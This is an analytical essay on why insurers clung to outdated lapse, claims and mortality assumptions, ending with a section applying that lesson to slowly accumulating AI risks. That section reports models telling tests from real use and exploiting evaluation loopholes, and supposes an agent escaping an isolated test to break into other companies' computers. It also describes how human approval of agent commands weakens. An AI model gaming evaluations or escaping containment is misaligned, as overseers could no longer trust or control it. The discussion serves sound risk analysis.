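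Penrose concluded that Equitable was "principally" to blame for its own misfortunes and that failures of regulation were secondary. He thought the regulatory system itself was inadequate, rather than a good system badly applied. Abraham thought the system had given officials strong powers that they failed to use. The reserves for the guarantees support her view, because GAD was able to demand them in 1998 under the existing rules. The final bonuses support Penrose's view, because the rules required no reserve for them and the trade department had thought such a requirement would be "over cautious".

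The FSA's internal review found that the agency had been too optimistic and badly prepared, and had taken more than a year to hold a meeting of its departments dedicated to Equitable, according to The Independent's *FSA accuses itself of inaction over downfall of Equitable Life*. Kay (2008), in *Equitable Life's lessons for the bank crisis*, defended the regulators, writing that in many respects they "emerge with credit" and that the society could meet its narrowly defined liabilities. His defense works if a regulator only has to make sure that insurers pay what they strictly owe. But British law also let regulators step in to protect customers' reasonable expectations, and customers could reasonably expect a final bonus.

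In January 2009 the government apologized for the failings it accepted. It described the old system as "reactive and unintrusive" and said regulators had not been required to second-guess insurers' commercial decisions. It accepted five of Abraham's ten findings in full and four in part, and rejected the one about Ranson's two jobs. In *Injustice unremedied* (2009), Abraham, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, replied that the government had quoted Penrose selectively. Penrose too had written that Ranson's two jobs gave regulators more reason to check the society's assumptions independently, and that the regulators' "challenge was ineffective".

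Abraham wanted the government to make up the difference between what customers lost at Equitable and what they would have lost with a comparable insurer. A committee of MPs supported her, according to the UK Parliament's *Committee reports on Equitable Life* (2008). The government replied that it was not generally appropriate to compensate people for regulatory failure. It offered discretionary payments to those who had suffered a "disproportionate impact" and asked a retired judge, Sir John Chadwick, to advise how much of the loss was the regulators' fault.

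In December 2010 Parliament passed a law to fund payments to customers. The government expected these to total about £1.5 billion, which happens to match the estimated cost of the guarantees. Campaign groups had put customers' losses at more than £4 billion.

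## Why the assumptions outlasted the evidence

Most of these failures had an early critic. Philip Gold warned about Canadian life policies in 1987, Gordon Trapnell about long-term care insurance in 1989, and Andrew Soundy about Equitable's bonus cuts in 1993. Knowing the outcome makes the right warnings easy to pick out, and makes the people who kept the old assumptions look careless. In the early 1990s, some actuaries wrote to the American task force on long-term care reserves that lapses would run much higher than their colleagues expected. They were wrong, but a regulator who read all the letters at the time could not easily have known whom to believe. It is fairer to judge the people who kept the old assumptions by what a careful person could have concluded from the evidence they had.

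### What insurers could have known, and when

In 1990 an insurer could have reasoned, as the Canadian Institute of Actuaries already had, that customers who forfeit more by leaving will leave less often. But the insurer had almost no data on customers who had held a policy for ten years. A small company that relied on the published American studies could have assumed a 9% lapse rate in good faith until after 2000.

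Large companies with their own records had less excuse. The five insurers that the GAO examined in 1993 already believed that customers were starting to keep their policies longer, perhaps because the policies had improved and agents explained them better. They told the auditors that they adjusted their lapse estimates to actual experience whenever they filed a new policy or asked for a rate increase, but the adjustments were too small.

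Insurers took much longer to learn about claims, because they can't observe a customer's claims at 85 until the customer turns 85. The average buyer was 72 in 1990, 13 years from that age, and is 57 today, 28 years from it. According to Eaton, many companies in 2000 still based their claims forecasts on a 1985 national survey of nursing homes.

Eaton's model, which used only what insurers knew at the time, estimated a 40% chance that policies from 2000 would need a rate increase. His committee chose some of the model's settings in 2016, so the estimate probably reflects a little hindsight. But insurers could have recognized that the forecasts were unreliable without foreseeing the size of later claims. Eaton reports that insurers in 2000 nevertheless regarded the product as fast-growing and relatively safe.

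### How far new data should move a forecast

Suppose an insurer has no lapse data for a new product and borrows a rate of 6% from another kind of insurance. It then observes 2,000 policy-years, meaning 2,000 policies for one year or 1,000 for two, and counts 50 lapses, a rate of 2.5%. Its new estimate should lie between the two rates, and the position depends on how much the borrowed rate deserves to count. If the insurer treats it as equivalent to K policy-years of real data, the estimate is

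(6% × K + 50) / (K + 2,000)

With K at 500, the borrowed belief adds 30 imaginary lapses, for a total of 80 in 2,500 policy-years, or 3.2%. The table shows the estimate for other values of K and the premium each one produces in the opening example.

| Weight of the borrowed 6%, in policy-years | New estimate | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | $453 |
| 500 | 3.2% | $400 |
| 2,000 | 4.25% | $330 |
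| 5,000 | 5.0% | $287 |
| No change at all | 6.0% | $236 |

An actuary who settles on 5% after looking at the new data gives an analogy with a different product the weight of 5,000 policy-years, two and a half times that of the real observations, though the choice may feel sensible. For comparison, Eaton's committee gave the insurers' own lapse assumption for 2000 a weight of 1,900, after more than a decade of sales.

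The weight also determines how long the error lasts. If each later year brings another 2,000 policy-years at 2.5%, an insurer that started with a weight of 500 reaches an estimate of 3.2% after one year, while one that started with 5,000 takes ten years.

Chance can't justify staying at 5%. If the true rate were 6%, the insurer would expect about 120 lapses, and luck would rarely move the count by more than about 20. A better defense is that the new data don't represent the future, because they may come from one company, from a good economy or from customers who bought only recently. An actuary with these doubts should give the data less weight. But with the borrowed belief weighted as 500 policy-years, the estimate stays at 5% only if the actuary counts the 2,000 policy-years of new data as only 200.

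Sometimes that would be right, as with ING's early data on its guaranteed annuities, which came from years of rising markets. In long-term care insurance, though, the known flaws in the data mostly made lapses look too high, so correcting for them would have moved an actuary further from the borrowed rate.

The example simplifies the history, because few insurers had a clear 2.5% figure in 1990. But by 1999 some companies had ultimate lapse rates as low as 2%, and for them the calculation is close to the real situation.

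### Eight explanations

The term "slow updating" doesn't explain why people with access to the data were slow to change their assumptions. The table compares eight common explanations with the cases.

| Explanation | Case that supports it | Case that undercuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error with a new product | Long-term care insurance around 1990, when almost nobody had owned a policy for 20 years | John Hancock's policies from 2012 to 2014, which it priced with 20 years of lapse data |
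| The wrong comparison product | Long-term care insurers that borrowed lapse rates from Medigap | Lincoln, which could consult Canadian results for a very similar product |
| Early signs that looked like success | Long-term care executives who judged their first five years by sales | CalPERS, which soon learned that its prices were too low |
| Competition that rewards the most optimistic seller | Penn Treaty's cheap policies of 1996 to 2001 | The CLASS plan, whose proposed $65 premium was too low with no rival bidding |
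| Pay and job turnover | GE's insurance managers, who were under pressure to avoid a loss | Equitable, where Headdon defended the bonus cuts in 1993 and again in 1998 |
| Accounting and approval rules | American loss ratio rules, which made it hard to charge for a safety margin | CalPERS, whose board could raise premiums by its own vote |
| Belief that prices could be corrected later | Consultants who recommended optimistic assumptions for long-term care | Canadian term-to-100, with premiums the insurer could never raise |
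| Regulators without data | The three states in the GAO's review | Equitable's regulators, who heard about the guarantee in 1993 |

Honest error and the wrong comparison product explain where the assumptions started much better than why they lasted. Eaton reports that insurers later priced long-term care policies with lapse rates similar to those on annuities, because they thought the benefits resembled an annuity. Those rates were a better guide than Medigap's, but they were still too high because annuity customers can often take their money with them when they leave.

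The belief that prices could be corrected later is the easiest explanation to test, because some insurers had given up the right to raise premiums. Sellers of term-to-100 and guaranteed universal life had done so, and they too overestimated how many customers would drop their policies. Insurers therefore made the mistake even without the right to raise premiums, though having that right may have made the mistake larger. Canadian insurers commonly assumed lapse rates of 3% to 5% and got 1% to 2%, while many American long-term care insurers, which could raise premiums, assumed 10% or more and got about 2%. Canadian regulators had required more cautious reserves, which probably explains part of this difference.

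The Canadian regulators' response also weakens the explanation that regulators lacked data. They had no better data on old customers than anyone else, but they calculated what would happen if nobody let a policy lapse, and they changed the reserve rules within about two years. American state regulators could have done the same calculation. However, the Canadian rules didn't apply to prices, and some Canadian actuaries kept assuming a 6% lapse rate.

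Accounting rules explain less than one might conclude from GE's history alone. Genworth followed the same rules, but it revised its claims forecasts in 2014 and told investors what its result depended on.

There is little evidence that pay or job turnover kept the assumptions in place. Agents earned most of their commission in the first year and had little reason to care about a lapse rate 20 years later, but they didn't choose the assumptions. Turnover would matter if actuaries and executives expected to be gone before the claims arrived. That is plausible for a 50-year contract but hard to show from the cases, and at Equitable the same people defended the same policy for years.

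In nearly all the cases, whoever corrected the assumption bore an immediate cost, while the later cost of leaving it alone fell largely on other people. A long-term care insurer that assumed fewer lapses had to charge more than its competitors. Correcting their assumptions would have forced GE's unit to report a deficit and Equitable to find £1.5 billion in reserves. These incentives don't fully explain the delay, though, because British annuity insurers were not especially quick to correct their assumptions after 2011, when doing so made them money.

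### The most optimistic seller

Competition can make an industry's policies too cheap even when its average forecast is right. Economists call this the winner's curse. In an auction for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field, the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the value most. In insurance the lowest price wins, so the seller with the most optimistic forecast gets the most customers.

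Suppose five companies sell the policy in the worked example, and the true lapse rate is 3%. They estimate it at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, so their average estimate is correct. Their premiums before expenses are as follows.

| Company's lapse estimate | Yearly premium | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $585 | none |
| 2% | $494 | 10% |
| 3% | $415 | 15% |
| 4% | $346 | 25% |
| 5% | $287 | 50% |

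The correct premium is $415. With these shares, the average customer pays about $342, which is 18% too little, and three-quarters of customers hold an underpriced policy. If everyone bought the cheapest policy, the shortfall would be 31%.

The most expensive policy here costs about twice as much as the cheapest. Eaton found the same spread among real long-term care policies in 2000. Lapse estimates ranging from 1% to 5% would be enough to produce it, although the real companies also differed in their claims forecasts and expenses. The highest premium was 1.6 times the lowest by 2007 and 1.45 times by 2014. Many sellers had left by then, and Eaton thinks those that remained worried less about market share. Better data would also have narrowed the spread, so the figures are consistent with the winner's curse but don't prove it.

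A bidder who understands the problem adds a margin, and a larger one when there is more uncertainty or there are more rivals. Long-term care insurers had reason to add a large margin in 2000. Eaton reports that under the loss ratio rules they added no explicit margin to claims, and that the overall safety margin of the six companies in his study averaged about 5%.

The winner's curse can be worse in insurance than in an auction, because a low price also gives customers a reason to keep their policies, as it did at Penn Treaty. The curse can't explain CLASS, which had no competitors, and it explains CalPERS only if the plan took its optimistic assumptions from the private market.

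### Do forecasters react too slowly?

Insurers cut their ultimate lapse assumptions several times, from roughly 10% around 1990 to 0.7% in 2014. By itself, this run of cuts is weak evidence that they were biased toward revising too slowly. A good forecast already includes any revision its maker can foresee, so its revisions should average zero, but in a particular case they can still all go the same way. Suppose an actuary thinks there is an 80% chance that the true rate is 2% and a 20% chance that it is 12%. The best single estimate is 4%, and four times out of five the data will then lower it steadily toward 2%. Uncertainty about lapse rates is skewed in a somewhat similar way because the rates can't go below zero.

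Better evidence comes from forecasts that researchers can score. Psychologists have long argued that people change their minds in the right direction but not far enough. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Small steps to accuracy*, using a forecasting tournament about world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. In their main sample, 515 people gave probabilities for events in 481 questions. The typical question was open for 81 days, and people could revise their answers at any time. The researchers then recalculated each person's forecasts as if every revision had been up to 30% larger or smaller.

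Larger revisions would have improved the final forecasts of 65% of the participants, and smaller ones would have helped 25%. The participants tended to under-react, but only slightly. The median forecaster would have done best with revisions 10% larger, and making everyone's revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the average error score by only 0.3%. By another measure in the same paper, the forecasts moved too much.

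An actuary with this typical bias who should lower an assumption from 6% to 3.2% would lower it to about 3.5%, so ordinary psychology does not explain stopping at 5%.

The tournament's short questions and simple incentives probably also made people quicker to change their minds than they would have been at an insurance company. The questions usually closed within months, and participants competed only on accuracy, so they had no sales to lose by changing a number. Atanasov and colleagues cite an earlier study of experts who adjusted statistical forecasts at work. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse and large ones made them better. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that the experts may have made the small ones mainly to show they were paying attention. An insurer that trimmed its assumed lapse rate from 10% to 8% may have been doing something similar.

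The best forecasters in the tournament revised often and in small steps. The top 2% of each season, whom the organizers called superforecasters, later made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample. People who often re-entered their old number did worse. The paper does not recommend small revisions as a technique, because they were enough only for good forecasters, whose first estimates were close. An insurer that starts with a rate borrowed from Medigap needs a large revision.

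The way news arrives may matter too. *Frog in the Pan* (Da, Gurun and Warachka, 2014) compared American companies whose shares had risen or fallen by similar amounts over a year, some through small moves on most days and others mainly through a few large jumps. Over the next six months, momentum, the return on past winners minus the return on past losers, was 5.94% for shares that had moved gradually and –2.07% for those that had jumped.

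The gradual group's momentum lasted about eight months and did not reverse afterward, as it probably would have if investors had overreacted. Professional analysts also made larger errors after gradual news. The effect was weaker for companies with more press coverage. When other researchers tested rival explanations of momentum on international data, only this one held up in every test, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

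Lower-than-forecast lapses are an extreme case of gradual news, because no single year's shortfall forces a review. The comparison is imperfect because investors who notice gradual news can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price within a year, while an outsider who suspected that an insurer's lapse forecast was wrong usually couldn't see the data.

### Choosing cases that failed

These cases were chosen because something went wrong, which makes insurers look worse than they are. Suppose companies launch 100 kinds of long-term policy and forecast the cost of each without bias, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 31%, the figure Eaton's committee used for claims forecasts in 2000. The six worst policies would then cost about 60% more than forecast, on average. Someone who studied only those six would conclude that insurers are reckless optimists, although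 half of the 100 policies had cost less than forecast.

Large losses are therefore poor evidence of bias, and so is the number of insurers that made the same mistake. Nearly all the long-term care insurers in Milliman's survey had tried to raise premiums, but they faced the same falling interest rates and the same tendency of customers to keep their policies, so their errors were closer to one shared mistake than to many independent ones.

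The order of events within each case is less vulnerable to this problem. Chance can make a forecast wrong, but it can't explain why GE's unit stopped using new claims data when the data became inconvenient, or why Lincoln assumed high lapses for so long after the Canadian studies. Even this evidence is selective, because investigators are drawn to failures. If another insurer ignored an actuary's doubts in 2016 and its claims then improved, no agency has published an order about it.

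### British life expectancy

Regularly published forecasts give a fairer sample because they include both good and bad ones. In January 2025, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a review comparing its population projections since 1971 with what had happened. On average, life expectancy at birth twenty years into a projection was 2.5 years higher than projected for men and 1.5 years higher for women. The problem was well known. According to *A new method of projecting populations* (2012), Shaw's 2007 review of 50 years of British projections had found that they systematically underestimated the fall in death rates.

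Forecasters were wrong in the same direction for decades. *Calibrating tomorrow* (Government Actuary's Department, 2026) reports that from the 1990s, better prevention and treatment of heart disease cut deaths among older people especially fast, repeatedly surprising actuaries and statisticians. Around 2011, the improvement slowed sharply. Most of the easier gains against heart disease had already been made, and pressure on health and social care after the financial crisis probably contributed. The ONS's projections from 2010 onward turned out too high. *ONS lowers life expectancy projections* (Healthcare Management) reports that girls born in 2023 could expect to live to 90.0 and boys to 86.7, 5.5 and 5.6 years less than projected in 2010.

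The official statisticians were slow in this direction too. Since 2010 they had assumed that death rates would eventually fall by 1.2% a year. They reduced this to 1.1% in the 2022-based projections, after more than ten years of improvements below 1.2%, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *2022-based population projections*. They had no customers to win, commissions to earn or losses to hide, so a forecaster can be slow without the incentives that insurers had.

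Some of this slowness is deliberate. In April 2026 the ONS kept the 1.1% rate, explaining that it changes assumptions only with strong justification, to keep its projections stable and comparable. Stability is valuable because the British government has promised public-sector workers pensions worth about £1.3 trillion, and a small change in assumed death rates moves that figure by billions. The ONS has also consistently underestimated net migration since the 1970s. It says a new trend must appear in the data for several years before it can base an assumption on it. Waiting is a sensible way to avoid reacting to noise, but it guarantees a late response to every real change.

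### When the correction brings a profit

Insurers that pay annuities lose money when customers live longer than forecast, so the slowdown in mortality improvement after 2011 was good for them. Legal & General, a large British annuity provider, reported releasing £332 million in 2017 from reserves it no longer expected to need. Of this, £206 million came from assuming slower future improvement and £126 million from updating its estimate of current death rates. In 2018 it reported releasing another £433 million, about 1% of the £44.5 billion in obligations that depended on how long people lived. It told investors it could do this because its assumptions had been "prudent against emerging longevity trends" (Legal & General, 2019).

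The correction raised profits, but the company didn't make it until six or seven years after the slowdown began. Even then it moved in steps, adopting the 2015 version of an industry model in 2017 and the 2016 version in 2018. So insurers that are slow to correct an assumption aren't always trying to avoid bad news. This case is imperfect evidence, because an insurer may like to spread good news over several years, and regulators prefer it to wait until it is sure. GE's insurance unit acted much faster in 2015, when it needed a more favorable forecast to avoid reporting a loss that year.

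The industry model comes from the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a British research body whose forecasts insurers and pension schemes use. Its recent results have started to move in the opposite direction, towards longer life expectancy. Death rates in England and Wales in 2025 were the lowest on record and 2% below those of 2024, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *CMI Model shows further rise in cohort life expectancy* (2026). This added about eight weeks to the life expectancy of men aged 65 and six weeks to that of women. Death rates in the first three quarters of 2026 were again a record low for that part of the year, according to Professional Pensions' *Mortality rates in 2026 continue to hit record lows, CMI finds* (2026).

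In May, the CMI's *Outlook for mortality improvements at different ages* (2026) estimated that a 2% fall in death rates over the whole of 2026 would raise life expectancy at 65 by around 1% in the CMI's model, twice the 0.5% threshold in its policy for reviewing the model. The ONS kept its main projection almost unchanged but raised the rate in its optimistic scenario from 1.5% to 1.9% a year. Insurers that released reserves because of the slowdown may yet want to rebuild some of them, and it is too early to say whether the forecasters who revised slowly or those who revised quickly were right.

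### What caution costs

Always assuming the worst, the simplest lesson to draw from the insurance failures, can leave annuity customers underpaid. At 5% interest, an insurer that expects to pay for 19 years when people live for 15 pays every customer 14% less than it could have afforded. Unless the contract returns the surplus, the money goes to shareholders, as Legal & General's releases did.

In the worked example for long-term care insurance, an insurer that assumed no lapses would charge $688 a year. If 2.5% of customers then lapsed each year, the right price would have been $453. The customers who stayed would have paid 52% too much, and some people who could have afforded the lower price would have gone without cover. Those who did buy might also have been sicker on average, as actuaries had feared would happen with the CLASS plan.

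It isn't always clear which assumption is the worst case. In long-term care insurance, assuming a high lapse rate is cautious for the first year and optimistic for the fifteenth. Longer lives hurt an insurer that pays annuities and help one that sells life insurance.

An insurer can charge a cautious price and return whatever it doesn't need, but it still has to judge when it is safe to return the money. Equitable's bonuses were supposed to work this way, but it paid retiring customers more than their share.

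Canada's regulators had to weigh these costs in 1984. In their example, a policy priced for no lapses needed a premium 59% higher than one priced for a 3% lapse rate that fell to 1% in old age. Canadian actuaries then adopted a 3% ceiling on assumed lapse rates, which was still somewhat optimistic but far closer to customers' actual lapse rates than what American insurers assumed for long-term care policies a few years later.

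## AI risks whose evidence builds up slowly

Long-term care insurers eventually learned how wrong they had been, because their customers grew old and filed claims. Some researchers think AI could do great harm without ever producing comparable evidence, or that the evidence could come too late for anyone to act on it.

### Harm without a decisive event

Most accounts of catastrophic AI risk involve a sudden event, such as a very capable system seizing control. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs, that gradually weaken institutions and public trust. None of these harms is catastrophic alone, but together they could make a society so much less resilient that it collapses after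 a shock it would once have survived.

Kasirzadeh's account still ends in a collapse that everyone would notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that people might not notice while it was happening. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, companies would need few workers, and those that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to competitors that didn't. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters.

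Kulveit and colleagues expect strong growth in the milder version of their scenario, with people living well on investments or government payments while they lose their say over what the economy produces. The underpriced policy in the worked example also looked healthy, with premium income 51% above plan after ten years. The comparison with insurance is an inference that no published work seems to make.

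*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, objects that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. The objection matters most for Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people at almost every kind of mental work. If AI stayed poor at a large part of that work, people would keep some of their bargaining power. Kasirzadeh's argument arguably depends less on continued progress, because many of the harms she lists come from systems that already exist. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify the critical level past which she thinks accumulated harm becomes dangerous. She leaves that to other work, so a forecaster can't tell how close a society is to that level.

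### Acting early or late

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts nominated by more than 30 countries helped guide, calls the policy problem an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects comes slowly. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

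Insurers faced the same dilemma, but they could calculate the cost of either mistake. In the worked example, an insurer that corrects its lapse assumption after ten years must charge 3.6 times the original premium, and one that assumes no lapses overcharges its loyal customers by about half. Nobody can do this calculation for AI's effect on public trust. People who disagree about when to act usually also disagree about how much harm acting too early or too late would do, and neither side can estimate that harm.

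The report by Bengio and colleagues came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025, a short delay by the standards of insurance studies. They wrote that coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely by themselves) could reliably finish some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the figure at three hours by April. He used the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. If Bengio and colleagues used the same measure, their figure was out of date by a factor of six within about two months of publication. They had already begun to publish updates between the yearly editions because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained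 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

### Whether people keep checking

Many companies rely on a person to approve what an AI agent does. The behavioral assumption is that people read what they approve and will keep doing so once approving becomes routine. The best evidence comes from programmers, who began using agents before most other workers.

In February 2026, Anthropic published usage data on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any of its steps in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic thought this suggested that trust accumulates steadily. It also cautioned, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the shift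 may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences, since Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default.

By August, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them, according to *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

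A 97% approval rate could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything bad or that nobody reads the prompts, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the command in one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%.

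| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

Testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Early catch rates are therefore a poor guide to later ones, just as first-year lapse rates were a poor guide to later lapse rates for insurers.

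Anthropic was using these results to justify making auto mode the default, and paid testers in an artificial environment had little of their own to lose. People did better in a smaller randomized experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Those who reviewed an agent's actions one by one approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Those who first wrote their own rules for what the agent could do approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them, and the gap remained when the researchers compared the same seven actions across the groups. People may relax when they believe a safeguard is already in place.

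A forecaster could therefore find evidence for a catch rate of 60%, 14% or 5%, depending on the setting. There is no good reason to apply any of these rates to nurses or bank clerks, the way insurers applied Medigap lapse rates to long-term care. Even among programmers, the average hides a lot of variation. In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the freedom people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of task.

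Checking also takes time that people may not have. Anthropic studied its own staff in October 2026. Fortin (2026) summarizes the results in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, a post on the blog of a company that sells tools for managing agents. By August, the agents that employees started were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

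Records of caught errors could look reassuring even as more harmful actions go unnoticed. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month, 1% of them harmful, and its user catches 60% of the harmful ones. The user catches six a month and misses four. Later the agent takes 10,000 actions a month and only 0.2% are harmful, but the user has become less attentive and catches 15% of those. The user now catches three a month and misses 17.

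| Per month | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions | 10 | 20 |
| Caught by the user | 6 | 3 |
| Not caught | 4 | 17 |

The agent has improved and reported errors have halved, but four times as much harm gets through. A manager who sees only the reports would probably conclude that supervision could be reduced further.

Apparent bad news can also be misread. Users who approve single commands with little scrutiny may be saving their attention for larger matters, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval. Anthropic's February data can also be read in more than one way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* emphasized that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, while The Decoder thought they did not intervene much more often. Nor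 is it careless to hand the checking to a better checker, and auto mode did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment. But a dangerous command that auto mode misses can get past everyone who relies on it, much as a wrong lapse rate from a shared source misled a whole industry, whereas one inattentive person's mistake usually damages only that person's work.

### Skills and learning

Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. How much this affects students probably depends on how they use the tools.

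A forecast that AI will improve education depends on a guess about how students will use it when they are alone. A chatbot can explain an equation or solve it, and a tired 15-year-old has an obvious reason to ask for the solution. The guess is hard to test because schools mostly see the finished work. If AI does the homework, marks go up whether or not the student has learned anything.

Poor results can overstate the harm. A student who does worse than earlier students on a test without AI may have lost something important, or may have stopped practicing a skill that no longer matters much. Calculators raised the same question, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a calculator still needed someone who understood when to use it, whereas AI increasingly handles that reasoning too. If they are right, the skills students lose will more often be ones they still need. It will take a long time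 to find out, because a study of one school year can't measure what a student can do at 30.

Adults may never learn some skills. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who expect AI to take over a kind of work have less reason to train for it, even before AI can do it. In that case the forecast helps cause the outcome. Penn Treaty's lapse forecast also affected what its customers did, but in a way that made the forecast wrong.

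### Jobs for young workers

The evidence on AI's effect on jobs seems mixed. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI had so far had no effect on overall employment, but that there were some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

These two findings are more compatible than they appear. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 5% leave each year, and employers hire 50 beginners a year to replace them. Then employers cut that hiring by 20%, to 40 a year. After three years, the group hired in the last three years is 20% smaller, but total employment has fallen by less than 3%, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. After ten years, total employment is 8% lower than at the start.

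A steady total is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the total responds late. Early claims gave long-term care insurers the same kind of good news. Relying on a steady total assumes that employers will keep hiring and training beginners even though AI could do their first few years of work more cheaply. An employer saves money immediately by not hiring and training them, but the shortage of experienced staff comes years later and falls partly on other employers.

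Blaming AI for every fall in youth hiring would be the opposite mistake. If youth hiring is falling everywhere, a fall in jobs exposed to AI is little evidence of AI's effect, and only the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs is informative. Even that difference can mislead, because employers may have over-hired for exposed jobs in earlier years, or hiring for those jobs may be more sensitive to interest rates.

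Entry-level jobs also matter for supervising AI, because people usually learn to recognize bad work by first doing simpler tasks themselves. If fewer young people get that practice, there will be fewer experienced people able to supervise AI. A forecaster who treats supervision and hiring as separate risks will underestimate both.

### Handing over decisions

People seem fairly careful about which decisions they give to AI. In the developer survey, 53% gave agents a high degree of independence in testing and 51% in writing documentation, but only 39% in security and compliance work and 34% in planning. Anthropic says its models could handle more autonomy than people grant them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". But Anthropic sells agents, so it has a reason to describe its customers' caution as unused capacity.

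Most of this delegation rests on the assumption that people can take back control if things go badly. Long-term care insurers similarly relied on being able to raise rates, but that option was worth much less by the time they needed it. An organization that has let AI choose its suppliers for five years may no longer employ anyone who knows them, and its competitors may have become too fast for it to go back to having people choose.

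Company records may overstate how much control people have over AI agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if an agent needs a person's approval to act but the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy implies. The company would still record each approved action as a human decision, much as insurers recorded some deaths as lapses.

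Growth would be the good news people are most tempted to overstate, for the reason Kulveit and colleagues give. It is just as easy to overstate the bad news by counting every delegated task as lost influence, since a programmer who lets an agent write the documentation has given up very little. Workers' share of American output might be a better sign than growth or the number of delegated tasks, because it has been stable for so long that a lasting fall would stand out. But it would probably fall only after companies had handed over a great deal, and it wouldn't show a change inside a government department where nobody's pay changes.

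### How AI differs from an insured population

Insurers can study today's 77-year-olds to learn how a 57-year-old customer might behave in 20 years, but nobody has yet used the AI systems of 2030. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of task AI could complete had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. At the faster rate, task length grows more than sixfold in a year. The joint study of lapses from 2000 to 2016 was still useful to actuaries when it came out five years after its data ended. A study of AI use with the same delay would describe products that nobody had used for years.

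AI forecasters can't build up decades of comparable data, so old evidence keeps losing its credibility. But they may discover a mistake within months, while insurers with a wrong claims forecast had to wait until their customers reached 85 to find out.

A more serious difference is that slow AI harms don't produce claims. An insurer's error eventually becomes an unpaid bill of a definite size, but a decline in human judgment produces no bill. GE's insurance unit could hide bad news in its forecast of future health for only a few years, because claims would have exposed it. Without claims, someone who expects society to adapt to AI can keep postponing the expected date indefinitely, and so can someone who expects a slow disaster. Test scores, youth employment and incident counts can partly substitute for claims, but each measures only part of the harm, and people will argue about how much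 of it AI caused.

Insurers could also keep counting the same thing, since a lapse in 2016 meant roughly what it had meant in 1990, yet their records were still poor. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, most of the prompts that had produced the 97% figure disappeared, so the figure has no obvious replacement. Unlike policyholders in an actuary's experience study, AI systems may also behave differently because they are being studied. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Test results may therefore look better than the behavior they are supposed to predict.

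Evidence about AI risks could also arrive all at once. For example, an AI agent could escape from a security test meant to be isolated from the outside world and break into another company's computers. No lapse study ever gave insurers evidence that sudden and alarming.

If people are like the investors in *Frog in the Pan*, such an incident would correct some beliefs faster than gradual news does. It would disprove the assumption that the test was isolated. But it would be much weaker evidence about how often such things happen, and no evidence about whether office workers still read what they approve. If no second break-in followed, people might take that as good news about slow risks, even though incidents of this kind don't measure them.

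### Forecasts of AI progress

The insurance cases suggest that forecasters cling to old assumptions, and recent forecasts of AI progress fit that pattern fairly well. Todd scored forecasts against about 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, while AI experts did better. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much.

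| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
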